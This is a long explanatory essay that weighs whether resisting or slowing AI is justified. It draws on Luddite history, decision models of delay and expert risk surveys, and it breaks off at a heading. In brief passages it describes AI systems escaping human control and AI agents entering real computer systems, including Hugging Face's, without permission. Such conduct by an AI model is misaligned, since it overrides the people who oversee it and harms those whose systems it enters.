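# Is "Luddite" Resistance to AI Justified if the Future with AI Could Be Dystopian?

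## Who the Luddites were and what resistance to AI means today

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1817, in a fight with their employers over pay, skill and the quality of the goods they made. They took their name from Ned Ludd, a legendary machine-breaker whose name they signed to their threats. "Luddite" is now an everyday insult for someone who dislikes new technology, and people apply it to those who want to slow, block or refuse artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these people want to protect livelihoods, while others believe that AI is leading to a dystopia, meaning a lasting future that most people living in it would have good reason to reject, whether or not humanity survives.

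Whether people are right to resist AI depends on how likely a dystopian future is, what would be lost by delaying AI, whose power a delay would increase, and whether and how anyone can slow AI down. The history of the Luddites can't answer these questions, but it is the place to start because "Luddite" is an insult based on the story that they feared machines and were overtaken by progress. The claim that they feared machines is mostly wrong.

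### Three trades and their machines

Luddism began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on the stocking frame, a hand-worked machine that was already two centuries old. Most of them lived in villages and rented their frames by the week, and they owed the rent whether they had work or not. Hosiers, the merchants who ran the trade, paid them by the piece. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, traces the trouble of 1811 to falling piece rates in a shrinking market, to speculators who had enlarged the workforce by buying up frames for the rental income, and to a new use for the wide frame. A proper stocking came off the frame as a tube, but the wide frame produced a flat sheet, which workers cut up and sewed into cheaper imitation stockings. Knitters had used wide frames for years to make pantaloons without complaint, but they objected to these "cut-ups" and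 to the women and half-trained apprentices who could make them for less. The University of Nottingham adds that middlemen sometimes paid in goods instead of money, which was another grievance.

The Luddite protests began in February 1811, when knitters in the village of Arnold slipped into workshops and removed the jack-wires that frames need to run, without breaking anything. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches as security for the employers' good behaviour. The employers would not bargain, and on 11 March a crowd at Arnold destroyed fifty or sixty frames in a night. Two weeks later, the hosiers of Nottingham met and condemned the violence, but also recommended a return to the old prices, which kept the summer quiet.

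Trade worsened in the autumn, more cut-ups appeared, and the attacks resumed. On 10 November a party of Luddites went to the house of a hosier at Bulwell. Gunfire killed one of them and drove the rest off, but they regrouped, forced their way in, and broke all the household furniture and every wide frame in the building. They left the standard frames alone. This selectiveness is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that they hated machinery, but they became less selective. By the end of the month they were also breaking ordinary frames that hosiers ran at reduced rates, and some that women worked. The knitters were partly defending their trade against people poorer and less organised than themselves.

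Workers in two other trades, with a different grievance, then took up Ludd's name. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, croppers trimmed the nap of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. They faced the shearing frame, which required far less skill. In and around Manchester, cotton weavers faced steam-powered looms. These looms stood in large factories, so attacking them took a crowd, and Binfield observes in *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) that the crowd often came from a food riot.

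The worst violence was in Yorkshire. Croppers began smashing shearing frames near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812. They then moved on to Leeds, where it took them about a fortnight to wreck most of the frames that weren't in the largest mills, or to frighten the owners into disabling them. On the night of 12 April, armed defenders beat off an assault on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Some of the croppers then tried to murder Cartwright and failed, but George Mellor and his companions killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. After that, the raiders searched for guns instead of machines.

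### Petitions, troops and the gallows

Most of these workers had first tried legal means. A statute from the reign of Edward VI had outlawed the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap of cloth ready for shearing. The croppers fought for years to have such rules enforced, but Parliament repealed the old woollen legislation in 1809. Mass petitions from the textile trades, one with a reputed 130,000 signatures, won no substantial concessions. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had also banned collective bargaining by trade unions, according to *The Pentrich Rising*, a study of a later revolt in the same region. In the late 1770s, the knitters had asked Parliament to regulate wages and apprenticeship, and when the bill failed they destroyed some 300 frames belonging to a hosier who had testified against it.

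In 1811 and 1812 the knitters alternated between bargaining and breaking frames. In November 1811 some hosiers raised their rates, and the men published a polite address of thanks listing the firms that had signed. Everyone understood that the listed firms could expect to keep their frames, but no one could hold the other hosiers to the higher rates. On 1 January 1812 the knitters issued a declaration claiming that a charter of Charles II empowered them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. Part of it survives in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. The claim had some basis, since the charter did provide for the destruction of frames making "spurious articles", and the knitters believed they were enforcing a law that the authorities had dropped.

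The authorities saw something close to insurrection. Nottingham's corporation offered £2,000 in rewards but had to admit that it had achieved very little. Some people stayed silent out of sympathy, and the town clerk complained that the whole trade was on the Luddites' side. Fear surely played a part too, because a proclamation of 23 December 1811, reproduced in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, promised death to anyone who informed. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) puts the number of soldiers the government sent at 12,000, well above the force Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in the Peninsula four years earlier.

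Frame-breaking was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. In the preamble to *The Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812, Parliament declared the existing provisions ineffective, and it made the offence punishable by death. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech to the House of Lords. The town clerk of Nottingham also objected, because his informants had told him they would stop talking once their evidence could hang a man. Judges seem never to have passed a death sentence under the Act, and the Nottinghamshire men tried that March faced transportation because they had committed their offences before it became law. Luddites were hanged under other statutes, mainly at York, where a special commission sent 17 men to the gallows in January 1813.

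With the East Midlands quieter, the knitters went back to Parliament in the spring of 1812 with a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Lords rejected it in July.

Luddism declined for several reasons besides the hangings. In Binfield's account, the croppers' campaign had ended by the winter of the York trials. He credits soldiers and spies, but also some concessions on wages and the use of machines, cheaper food, and the withdrawal of the Orders in Council, the wartime trade restrictions that had closed foreign markets to British cloth. Frame-breaking resumed in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816 and died out in 1817.

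### What the Luddites were fighting

Randall argues that the image of the Luddites as men terrified of machines owes a good deal to the Victorians' pride in their own industry. In 1952, Hobsbawm complained that specialists still described the movement as a pointless frenzy, and he set out to show that it had been a sensible tactic. He called it "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase later historians have had to address.

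A strike works only if the employer cannot replace the strikers, and knitters who lived in scattered villages, with no strike fund, were easy to replace. But nobody could work on a broken frame. Wrecking frames therefore kept replacements from working, as picket lines did later, and employers faced the threat of it even in quiet times. Hobsbawm found confirmation in an 1814 letter from Nottingham's town clerk, who remarked that knitters who owned their frames could hurt a firm simply by stopping work. Where the firm owned the frames, the clerk wrote, it had the men in its control, and breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce it.

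Hobsbawm accepted that some workers opposed new machines as such, but he thought this hostility was less common and more selective than legend had it. Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to twenty-four spindles, which fitted into a cottage, and destroyed the larger ones that suited only a factory. Coal miners rioted often, but they made no serious trouble over devices that left the position of the men who cut the coal unchanged.

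E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), emphasized the grievance behind Luddism. In a passage that Griffin quotes, he placed the movement at the "crisis point" when the state was scrapping laws that had protected working people and imposing a free market against their will. This is compatible with Hobsbawm's reading, which concerns the Luddites' method, but Thompson's applies more widely. In his account, the Luddites were disputing who had the right to change the rules of a trade, and a higher piece rate would not have settled that.

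Some of the older view holds for Yorkshire. Randall himself says that the conflict there was far more directly one of man against machine, and the croppers wanted the shearing frames gone on any terms. This can be called hostility to technology, but it did not come from ignorance. The croppers expected the frames to destroy their trade entirely, and Randall thinks they were right.

Hobsbawm thought machine-breaking was less hopeless than the popular story suggests. He granted that it could never have held up industrial capitalism as a whole, but credited it with local delays. The Wiltshire shearmen's campaign of 1802 postponed mechanisation in their district for years, and after farm labourers wrecked threshing machines across southern England in 1830, the machines never returned on the old scale.

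### Neo-Luddism and Bill Joy

For most of the next century and a half, people rarely called themselves Luddites. In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning tried to reclaim the word in an essay, "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto", which compared critics of modern technology to the desperate craftsmen of 1811. Her aims were much broader than those of the craftsmen, who had objected to such things as the width of a stocking frame. She wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies and genetic engineering. The loose movement around her and the writer Kirkpatrick Sale became known as neo-Luddism and questioned technological progress in general. A congress of its adherents met at Barnesville, Ohio, in April 1996 and endorsed passive resistance. It explicitly rejected violence because Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had killed three people and injured 23 with home-made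 bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a solitary campaign against industrial society.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that nuclear weapons had stayed in the hands of large governments because they took rare materials and enormous sums to build. Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would not be limited in this way, and they might make humans an endangered species. He thought their development could gain a momentum that no single inventor intended, as the atomic scientists had discovered, and he concluded that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work.

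Critics raised objections that still shape the debate over AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked what Joy would tell cancer patients waiting for the treatments he proposed to cancel. In 2010, the legal scholar John McGinnis thought that a prohibition on advanced AI would fail because a state could hide its research and its treaty partners could not check. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision because he had projected how the machines would develop without considering how society would respond to them.

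The knitters could point to their current piece rates, whereas Joy was asking people to give up something useful now to prevent a harm that might arrive decades later, which is harder to justify. Many of AI's present opponents are asking for the same kind of sacrifice, including some people who seem unlikely Luddites. In December 2015, according to The Conversation, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates shared a nomination for a "Luddite Award" because they had warned about the dangers of AI.

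### What people who resist AI want

Resistance to AI today has at least seven different aims, and an argument for one may be no argument at all for another.

Personal refusal is the simplest form of resistance. The members of New York's Luddite Club, who founded it as teenagers, carry flip phones, read printed books and meet in parks. Some scholars and artists decline to use AI in their own work. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, calls this "AI abstinence" and doubts that many people can keep it up, because doing so under real economic pressure takes an extreme commitment. Refusal protects the refuser's conscience, and perhaps their attention, but has little effect on the technology.

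Bargaining over how AI is used is the closest thing today to what the knitters did. When Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, one fear was that studios would have AI write a script and then hire a human to fix it at the lower fee for a rewrite. Most of the writers did not object to the software as long as they decided when to use it. A contract can satisfy people who want a say in how AI is used. It may also slow the spread of AI through an industry, but it does not restrict AI research.

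Others oppose data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. A data center needs land, electricity and usually some official's permission, so a town can fight one without influencing the company's laboratories. Its residents may care only about power bills and noise. Whatever their motive, blocking a data center counts as slowing AI if AI advances or spreads later as a result, so it doesn't count if the company builds the same data center on the same schedule in a neighboring county.

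Regulation covers everything from disclosure rules to licences for the most capable systems. Much of it, like a building code, is not Luddite, and many of its supporters want AI to go ahead. A pause goes further by temporarily stopping the training or release of the most capable systems, so it mainly affects frontier developers, the few companies that train the best models of their time. A ban has no set end. Some people would ban only superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, and would leave present systems on the market. A pause is hard to keep distinct from a ban in practice, because its supporters must say what would end it.

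The last form of resistance is sabotage, the only one that the popular image of the Luddite includes. It ranges from corrupting companies' training data to physically attacking equipment. The harm it does also varies widely, as the removal of the jack-wires at Arnold shows.

### Two kinds of skeptic

An AI skeptic may doubt that AI can do what its makers claim, or that it will do good. One person can hold both doubts, but they lead to different fears. Somebody who thinks the technology is mostly hype has little reason to worry about superintelligence, but some reason to worry about a financial bubble or bad software in hospitals. Somebody who doubts that AI will do good has more reason to worry each time its abilities advance. Hawking, Musk and Gates had only the second doubt, and they were alarmed because they took the technology seriously.

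Williams, of the Center for Astrophysics at Harvard and the Smithsonian, is another. In the paper, Williams accepts that AI works but objects that companies take knowledge that millions of people built and shared, turn it into private wealth, and make possible a flood of low-quality text that damages the scientific literature the companies drew on.

People who doubt AI's abilities may still fear it, however, because a technology can weaken workers well before it does their work as well as they do. The screenwriters assumed that AI wrote badly, but they feared that a studio could use a poor machine draft to reclassify the writer's job and pay less for it. The wide frame likewise undercut a machine that made better stockings.

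### Four dystopias

People who say that AI is leading somewhere terrible have at least four places in mind.

The first is loss of human control, which could, at the extreme, end in extinction. In this scenario, AI systems more capable than people pursue goals that people did not choose and can no longer correct. Joy included this among several dangers in his essay, warning that computers might become more intelligent than people and that robots might rebel. Extinction fits the definition of a dystopia a little awkwardly because nobody would be left to reject it, but everyone alive beforehand would have had enough reason to reject it.

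The second is concentrated control, in which the machines obey a few people, firms or governments who decide matters for everyone else and cannot be removed. Joy also worried that only a wealthy elite would command the robots and that it might then decide everyone else's fate. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate. Capable AI might end that dependence, and with it the usual way tyrannies fall. Lock-in is the point after which the people living under an outcome can no longer reverse it.

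The third is mass loss of work and bargaining power, and it is the one a framework knitter would recognise. People keep their votes and legal rights, but employers no longer need them, so threatening to strike has no effect. A generous state, for instance, might replace their lost income, but their bargaining power would be harder to replace, and without it they would depend on that generosity continuing.

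The fourth is a comfortable but diminished life. Nobody is poor or in danger, and AI does whatever is difficult, including much of the thinking. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is the familiar depiction of people who are content with such a life. Joy discussed a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would take over ordinary human activities and that people would eventually get used to it. People disagree about whether getting used to it makes it all right. A dystopia, as defined here, is a future that people would have good reason to reject, but those living in this one might never notice the reason. It is the most contestable of the four because someone else has to tell contented people that they have lost something.

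These futures can overlap, and one might lead to another, but they are different predictions. Evidence that AI will take most jobs is not evidence that it will escape control, and a measure that guards against one of the four may do nothing about the others or make them more likely.

### AI in October 2026

In 2008, *Wired* revisited Joy's essay and reported that the technologies he feared were still well short of his scenario. As late as 2023, sympathisers of the striking screenwriters could assume that no AI system could write a usable script on its own. Critics can no longer rely much on such assurances. Williams, writing in October 2026 and clearly critical of the industry, finds the claim that AI is all smoke and mirrors untenable. Williams grants that, in at least some situations, AI tools make possible technical projects that would previously have been unthinkable, and that they have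 sharply cut the cost of certain activities.

That concession carries more weight coming from an opponent than a developer's announcement would. The concession is about how useful AI is now, not how fast it is improving, and Williams deliberately leaves out forecasts, considering them an unreliable basis for debate. Still, about three years separate the screenwriters' confidence from the astronomer's concession. People can argue about what AI companies are taking from writers and scientists based on what the systems already do, but anyone who puts a date on superintelligence, or on the end of most paid work, has to extrapolate.

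## The argument from a possible dystopia to slowing AI

People who want to slow AI because they fear where it leads have to argue from a possibility. To get from there to the conclusion that someone should slow AI, they need four premises:

1. A dystopia is likely enough to matter.
2. It would be hard to reverse.
3. Slowing AI makes it less likely.
4. Slowing AI costs less than it saves.

The claim that the future with AI "could be dystopian" supports only the first premise, and only weakly, because many things could happen. Someone may be sure that AI will lead to disaster and still oppose a pause if they think it would change nothing or bring the disaster closer.

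Advocates of slowing AI tend to focus mostly on the danger. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe argues that the stakes are so high that humanity should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the smartest people at nearly everything, until it is far more confident of the result. Yet he does not support an immediate pause on all frontier development, which he thinks is infeasible and "not quite warranted just yet", and he concedes that a pause without nearly universal participation would be only a minor delay. More evidence of danger would not change how little such a partial pause could achieve.

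### When delay pays

Some simple arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that a good outcome is worth B and a dystopia costs D, and that the probability of dystopia without any delay is p₀. The expected value of going ahead is then (1 − p₀)B − p₀D, which is the same as B − p₀(B + D). A delay costs c whatever happens and changes the probability to p₁, so the expected value of delaying is B − p₁(B + D) − c. Delay is the better choice when

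(p₀ − p₁)(B + D) > c.

The sum B + D appears because a society that avoids dystopia escapes the bad outcome and also gets the good one.

Suppose B and D are both 100 and delay itself causes a loss of 5. If delay cuts the probability of dystopia from 20% to 15%, the gain is 0.05 × 200 = 10, twice the loss. If delay cuts the probability only to 19%, the gain is 2 and delay is a mistake, even though the initial danger is the same. Delay breaks even if the probability falls by 2.5 percentage points. If delay raises the probability, the left side of the inequality is negative, so delay is a mistake however bad the dystopia would be.

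The original probability of dystopia still matters because it limits how much a delay can gain. If that probability is 2%, even a delay that removed the danger entirely would gain only 4, which is less than the 5 lost by delaying.

People who fear extinction may reply that 100 is absurdly low for D. If D is 10,000, lowering the probability of dystopia by a twentieth of a percentage point is enough to offset the loss of 5 from delay. But raising the probability by the same amount would do as much harm as lowering it does good. A larger D therefore makes it more urgent to know whether delay raises or lowers the probability, but doesn't help anyone find out. The answer may also differ from one dystopia to another. A delay might make it 5 points less likely that AI escapes human control but 4 points more likely that a few people end up in control of everyone else, for instance by letting a less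 scrupulous government take the lead. If the two dangers don't overlap, the overall probability of dystopia falls by one point. With D at 100, that is a gain of 1, which is too small to offset the loss of 5.

### What people do with the time

Delay alone does not make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. In the model, two hazards can lead to catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. "State hazard" is the danger of having a system of a given ability in the world at all, so it accumulates with every month of use. "Step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the company advances, not how fast.

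Slowing down therefore leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. At a hazard of 1% a month, a year of waiting carries about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The delay increases the overall risk unless researchers use that year to reduce the danger from later systems by more than this. In his model of when to launch superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise weighs the safety gained by waiting another month against the exposure it adds.

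Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. Gan relies on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for his numbers. In its worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the hazard near or below 1% a month and to let no milestone arrive more than a year late, because a rival might otherwise catch up. Researchers must halve the final system's danger nearly six times to meet the 1% limit. At the productivity Gan assumes, that takes at least 17.2 months with all the company's computing power devoted to safety, and the timetable allows 30 months. If the research is only half as productive, it takes more than 34 months, and the regulator has to break one of the promises.

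When both promises are feasible, the benefit can be large. Gan's company first puts everything into safety research, then follows its original path. By then its supply of computing power has grown, so the same capability research takes a smaller share and leaves more for safety. Even at the lowest productivity for which this plan keeps both promises, it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. A fall of 67 percentage points would justify almost any delay, but the 75% is a forecaster's judgment, and so is the productivity used to calculate the 8%. The model is more useful for showing that the design of a pause matters. A company that stopped all its research, including safety research, but kept serving customers would add exposure without learning anything to offset it.

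### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

People might reasonably risk a dystopia for the sake of large benefits if they could later undo it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it by the time it has occurred. One of its examples is nuclear weapons, which permanently altered the calculations of great powers. Extinction meets this definition, and a tyranny that no longer needed human soldiers or clerks might meet it too.

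It is harder to say whether the risk of a slow decline would justify slowing AI. Some researchers, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Jan Kulveit, have described how people might gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and politics until they could no longer recover it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, and he thinks these conflicts could redirect or reverse the decline. His objection is a good reason to doubt that gradual decline is irreversible, but a poor reason to oppose resistance, since resistance would be part of any reversal. It also does little to address a sudden loss of control, which would leave no time to organize.

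When a decision is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even if it does nothing to reduce the danger. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. Development is permanent, whereas leaving the land alone keeps both choices open, and people may later learn more about what the wilderness is worth. This gives preservation extra value, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Economists call it "quasi-option value", a form of option value that the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

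The numbers above illustrate this. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of proving disastrous, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Now suppose a delay would lose 5 units of value but reveal whether the technology is disastrous. Society would then adopt the technology only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 80 − 5 = 75. The technology is as dangerous as before, but people can now decline it. If the delay reveals nothing, they will adopt the technology anyway, and the expected value drops to 55.

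Waiting may not teach anyone much about AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But researchers learned much of what they know about AI systems by building and using them. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, as the OECD notes of policies in general. For example, a patient who dies during a pause cannot benefit from a cure that arrives after it.

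AI also differs from the wilderness in that it can be developed by degrees. Hanemann warned in another paper, *Information and the concept of option value*, that some conclusions about option value need modifying when this is possible. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyze such a case, in which a company scales up an irreversible technology and learns about it both "by doing" and "by waiting", since some side effects appear only with time. The company may not bear all the harm it causes, or may take more than its share of the gains, so it is inclined to go too fast.

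Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. A company that goes slower than the cap does no harm on balance, because going slower preserves the chance to stop if bad news arrives. The regulator also has no incentive to abandon the rule later. This is a strong argument for advancing in steps, with a check before each one. But it assumes a regulator who wants what society wants and can enforce the cap, and it leaves out rival companies and countries.

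### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how quickly a technology like AI should spread through an economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even after it became clear that they harmed learning. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

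More surprisingly, Acemoglu and Lensman find that once damages are large enough, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so its potential harm grows with its potential benefit. When the benefits are growing quickly, most of them also lie in the future, so a short delay hardly reduces them. The planner in their model has no dislike of risk and would gamble at fair odds, but still wants to avoid getting stuck with a harmful technology.

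In their numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuses as well. If there is going to be a disaster, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot give it up. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and after almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

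These figures deserve some suspicion. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the estimated chance of a disaster falls very slowly, to only about 8% after 20 years without one. The figures also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which implies that no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case. The case for early use would be stronger if the technology were already much better when it arrived.

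Like Arrow and Fisher, they assume that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach society more or add to the danger, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their more robust conclusion is that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and that keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time can help. This supports regulating the use of AI in stages more directly than it supports pausing the training of new systems, which the model does not represent.

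### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

These calculations require probabilities, but some opponents of AI prefer to argue without them. They appeal to the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody should go ahead with a potentially dangerous activity until its promoters have shown it to be safe. On this view, AI companies bear the burden of proof, and uncertainty about safety is a reason not to proceed.

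The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because restrictions also create risks. For example, nobody can show that it is safe to build superintelligence or to go without it, since it might have stopped a pandemic or cured a common disease. The principle seems to give guidance only because people apply it to one set of dangers and forget the other. Sunstein objected to precaution as a general policy, but he accepted a narrower rule for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

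In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when precaution is reasonable. He started from John Rawls's discussion of "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is usually far too cautious, since anyone who followed it consistently would never cross a road. Gardiner argued that it makes sense when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. He added that the threats must be realistic, not merely imaginable.

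The case for precaution about superintelligence meets some of Gardiner's conditions, since reliable probabilities are missing and extinction is plainly unacceptable. But many people care a great deal about the potential gains. A healthy person might be content with today's medicine, while someone with an incurable cancer would not be, which was Ray Kurzweil's complaint against Bill Joy. Maximin also favors slowing only if the worst result of slowing is tolerable. If slowing could lead to a permanent tyranny, both options have an unacceptable worst case and the rule gives no clear answer. Gardiner's conditions thus fit a temporary halt to superintelligence, with safeguards against abuse by whoever enforces it, much better than they fit opposition to AI in general, which would cover technologies like translation software, few uses of which have an unacceptable worst case.

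### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The newest large survey of AI researchers is the fourth in a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, and about a tenth replied, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

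The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the systems of the past year and a half. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from frontier developers, who publish less at those venues than they used to. The wording of the questions also has a large effect on the answers. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave even odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098. AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ* that critics have underestimated the survey's method. Even with a careful method, though, a figure of 10% for an unprecedented event is an opinion about the future rather than a measurement.

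In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Even with practical safeguards in place, they left five above that level, including the centralization of power and the combination of inequality and unemployment. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. The world has recovered from losses of that size, so most of these catastrophes need not be dystopias. IDM also cites an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century, a much narrower and more final event.

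A recent poll is weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026 and found almost 40% in favor of slowing the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favor slowing or stopping. Almost half of the 103 expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but people can expect a good outcome and still want development to slow down.

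Some of the starkest estimates come from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Insiders know the newest systems best, but warning that a product is dangerous can also make it sound valuable. The New York legislator Alex Bores complained to his followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His complaint is a reason to distrust corporate promises of restraint, but a weaker reason to distrust Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic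 because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February, was more guarded. It found that AI systems at that time lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, although they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous work. It also found that experts disagreed widely about the danger. Later in 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot always contain their agents, but much weaker evidence of a lasting loss of control, because people were able to respond.

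The share of the risk that a delay must remove depends on which estimate is used. With B and D at 100 and a loss of 5 from delaying, the delay must lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. That is roughly a seventh of the mean estimate of about 18%, a quarter of the median of 10%, and five-sixths of an estimate of 3%. Any pause would struggle to remove five-sixths of the risk.

No survey described here measured how far slowing AI would lower the risk. AI Impacts came closest by asking researchers which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. These researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, were therefore evenly split on whether to speed up or slow down. They agreed far more about safety research, which 72% wanted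 to expand.

### If AI turns out to be overrated

Anyone who doubts AI's abilities has reason to give lower figures than these. If AI systems never become capable enough to escape control or to let a tyrant rule without human helpers, slowing AI would not prevent a catastrophe. But the same doubt weakens the main objection to slowing AI, that it would postpone great benefits.

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is one chance in ten that AI will become powerful enough either to ruin the world or to transform medicine. The expected gain from delay and the expected loss of cures are then both a tenth of what they would be if such AI were certain, so which is larger doesn't change. Opponents of delay therefore can't dismiss superintelligence as hype when discussing danger and then object that waiting would postpone its cures. But some drawbacks of a pause, such as the cost of enforcing it, don't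 depend on how powerful AI becomes, so someone who thinks such AI is very unlikely still has little reason to support a pause for fear of catastrophe.

The comparison changes if the benefits and the dangers come from different systems. natezsharpe would keep tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and forgo only AI that combines high intelligence with generality and autonomy. Pausing that kind of AI would delay far fewer cures if narrow tools can deliver most of them, but not if the hardest diseases need the most capable systems.

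The more ordinary harms remain in either case. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that AI's effect on economic growth might fizzle out, and separately lists the weakening of workers' power and the spread of misinformation among AI's concrete risks. These harms don't require superintelligence. The screenwriters were worried about bad machine drafts, and 83% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But many of these harms come from particular uses of existing systems, which would stay in use if the next generation were delayed.

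## What delay would cost

The largest loss anyone has attributed to delaying AI is human life. Superintelligence might cure fatal diseases, so each year without it might bring deaths that it would have prevented. Bostrom (2026) built a series of models from this idea in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (version 1.0) and concluded that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

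Bostrom was partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation than like someone playing Russian roulette, the comparison some writers have made. The patient may die on the operating table, but each day without surgery also carries a small risk, and these risks add up. A better surgeon might become available later, but the patient could die before then.

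Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we decide. In practice, he counts the people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper.

### Now or never

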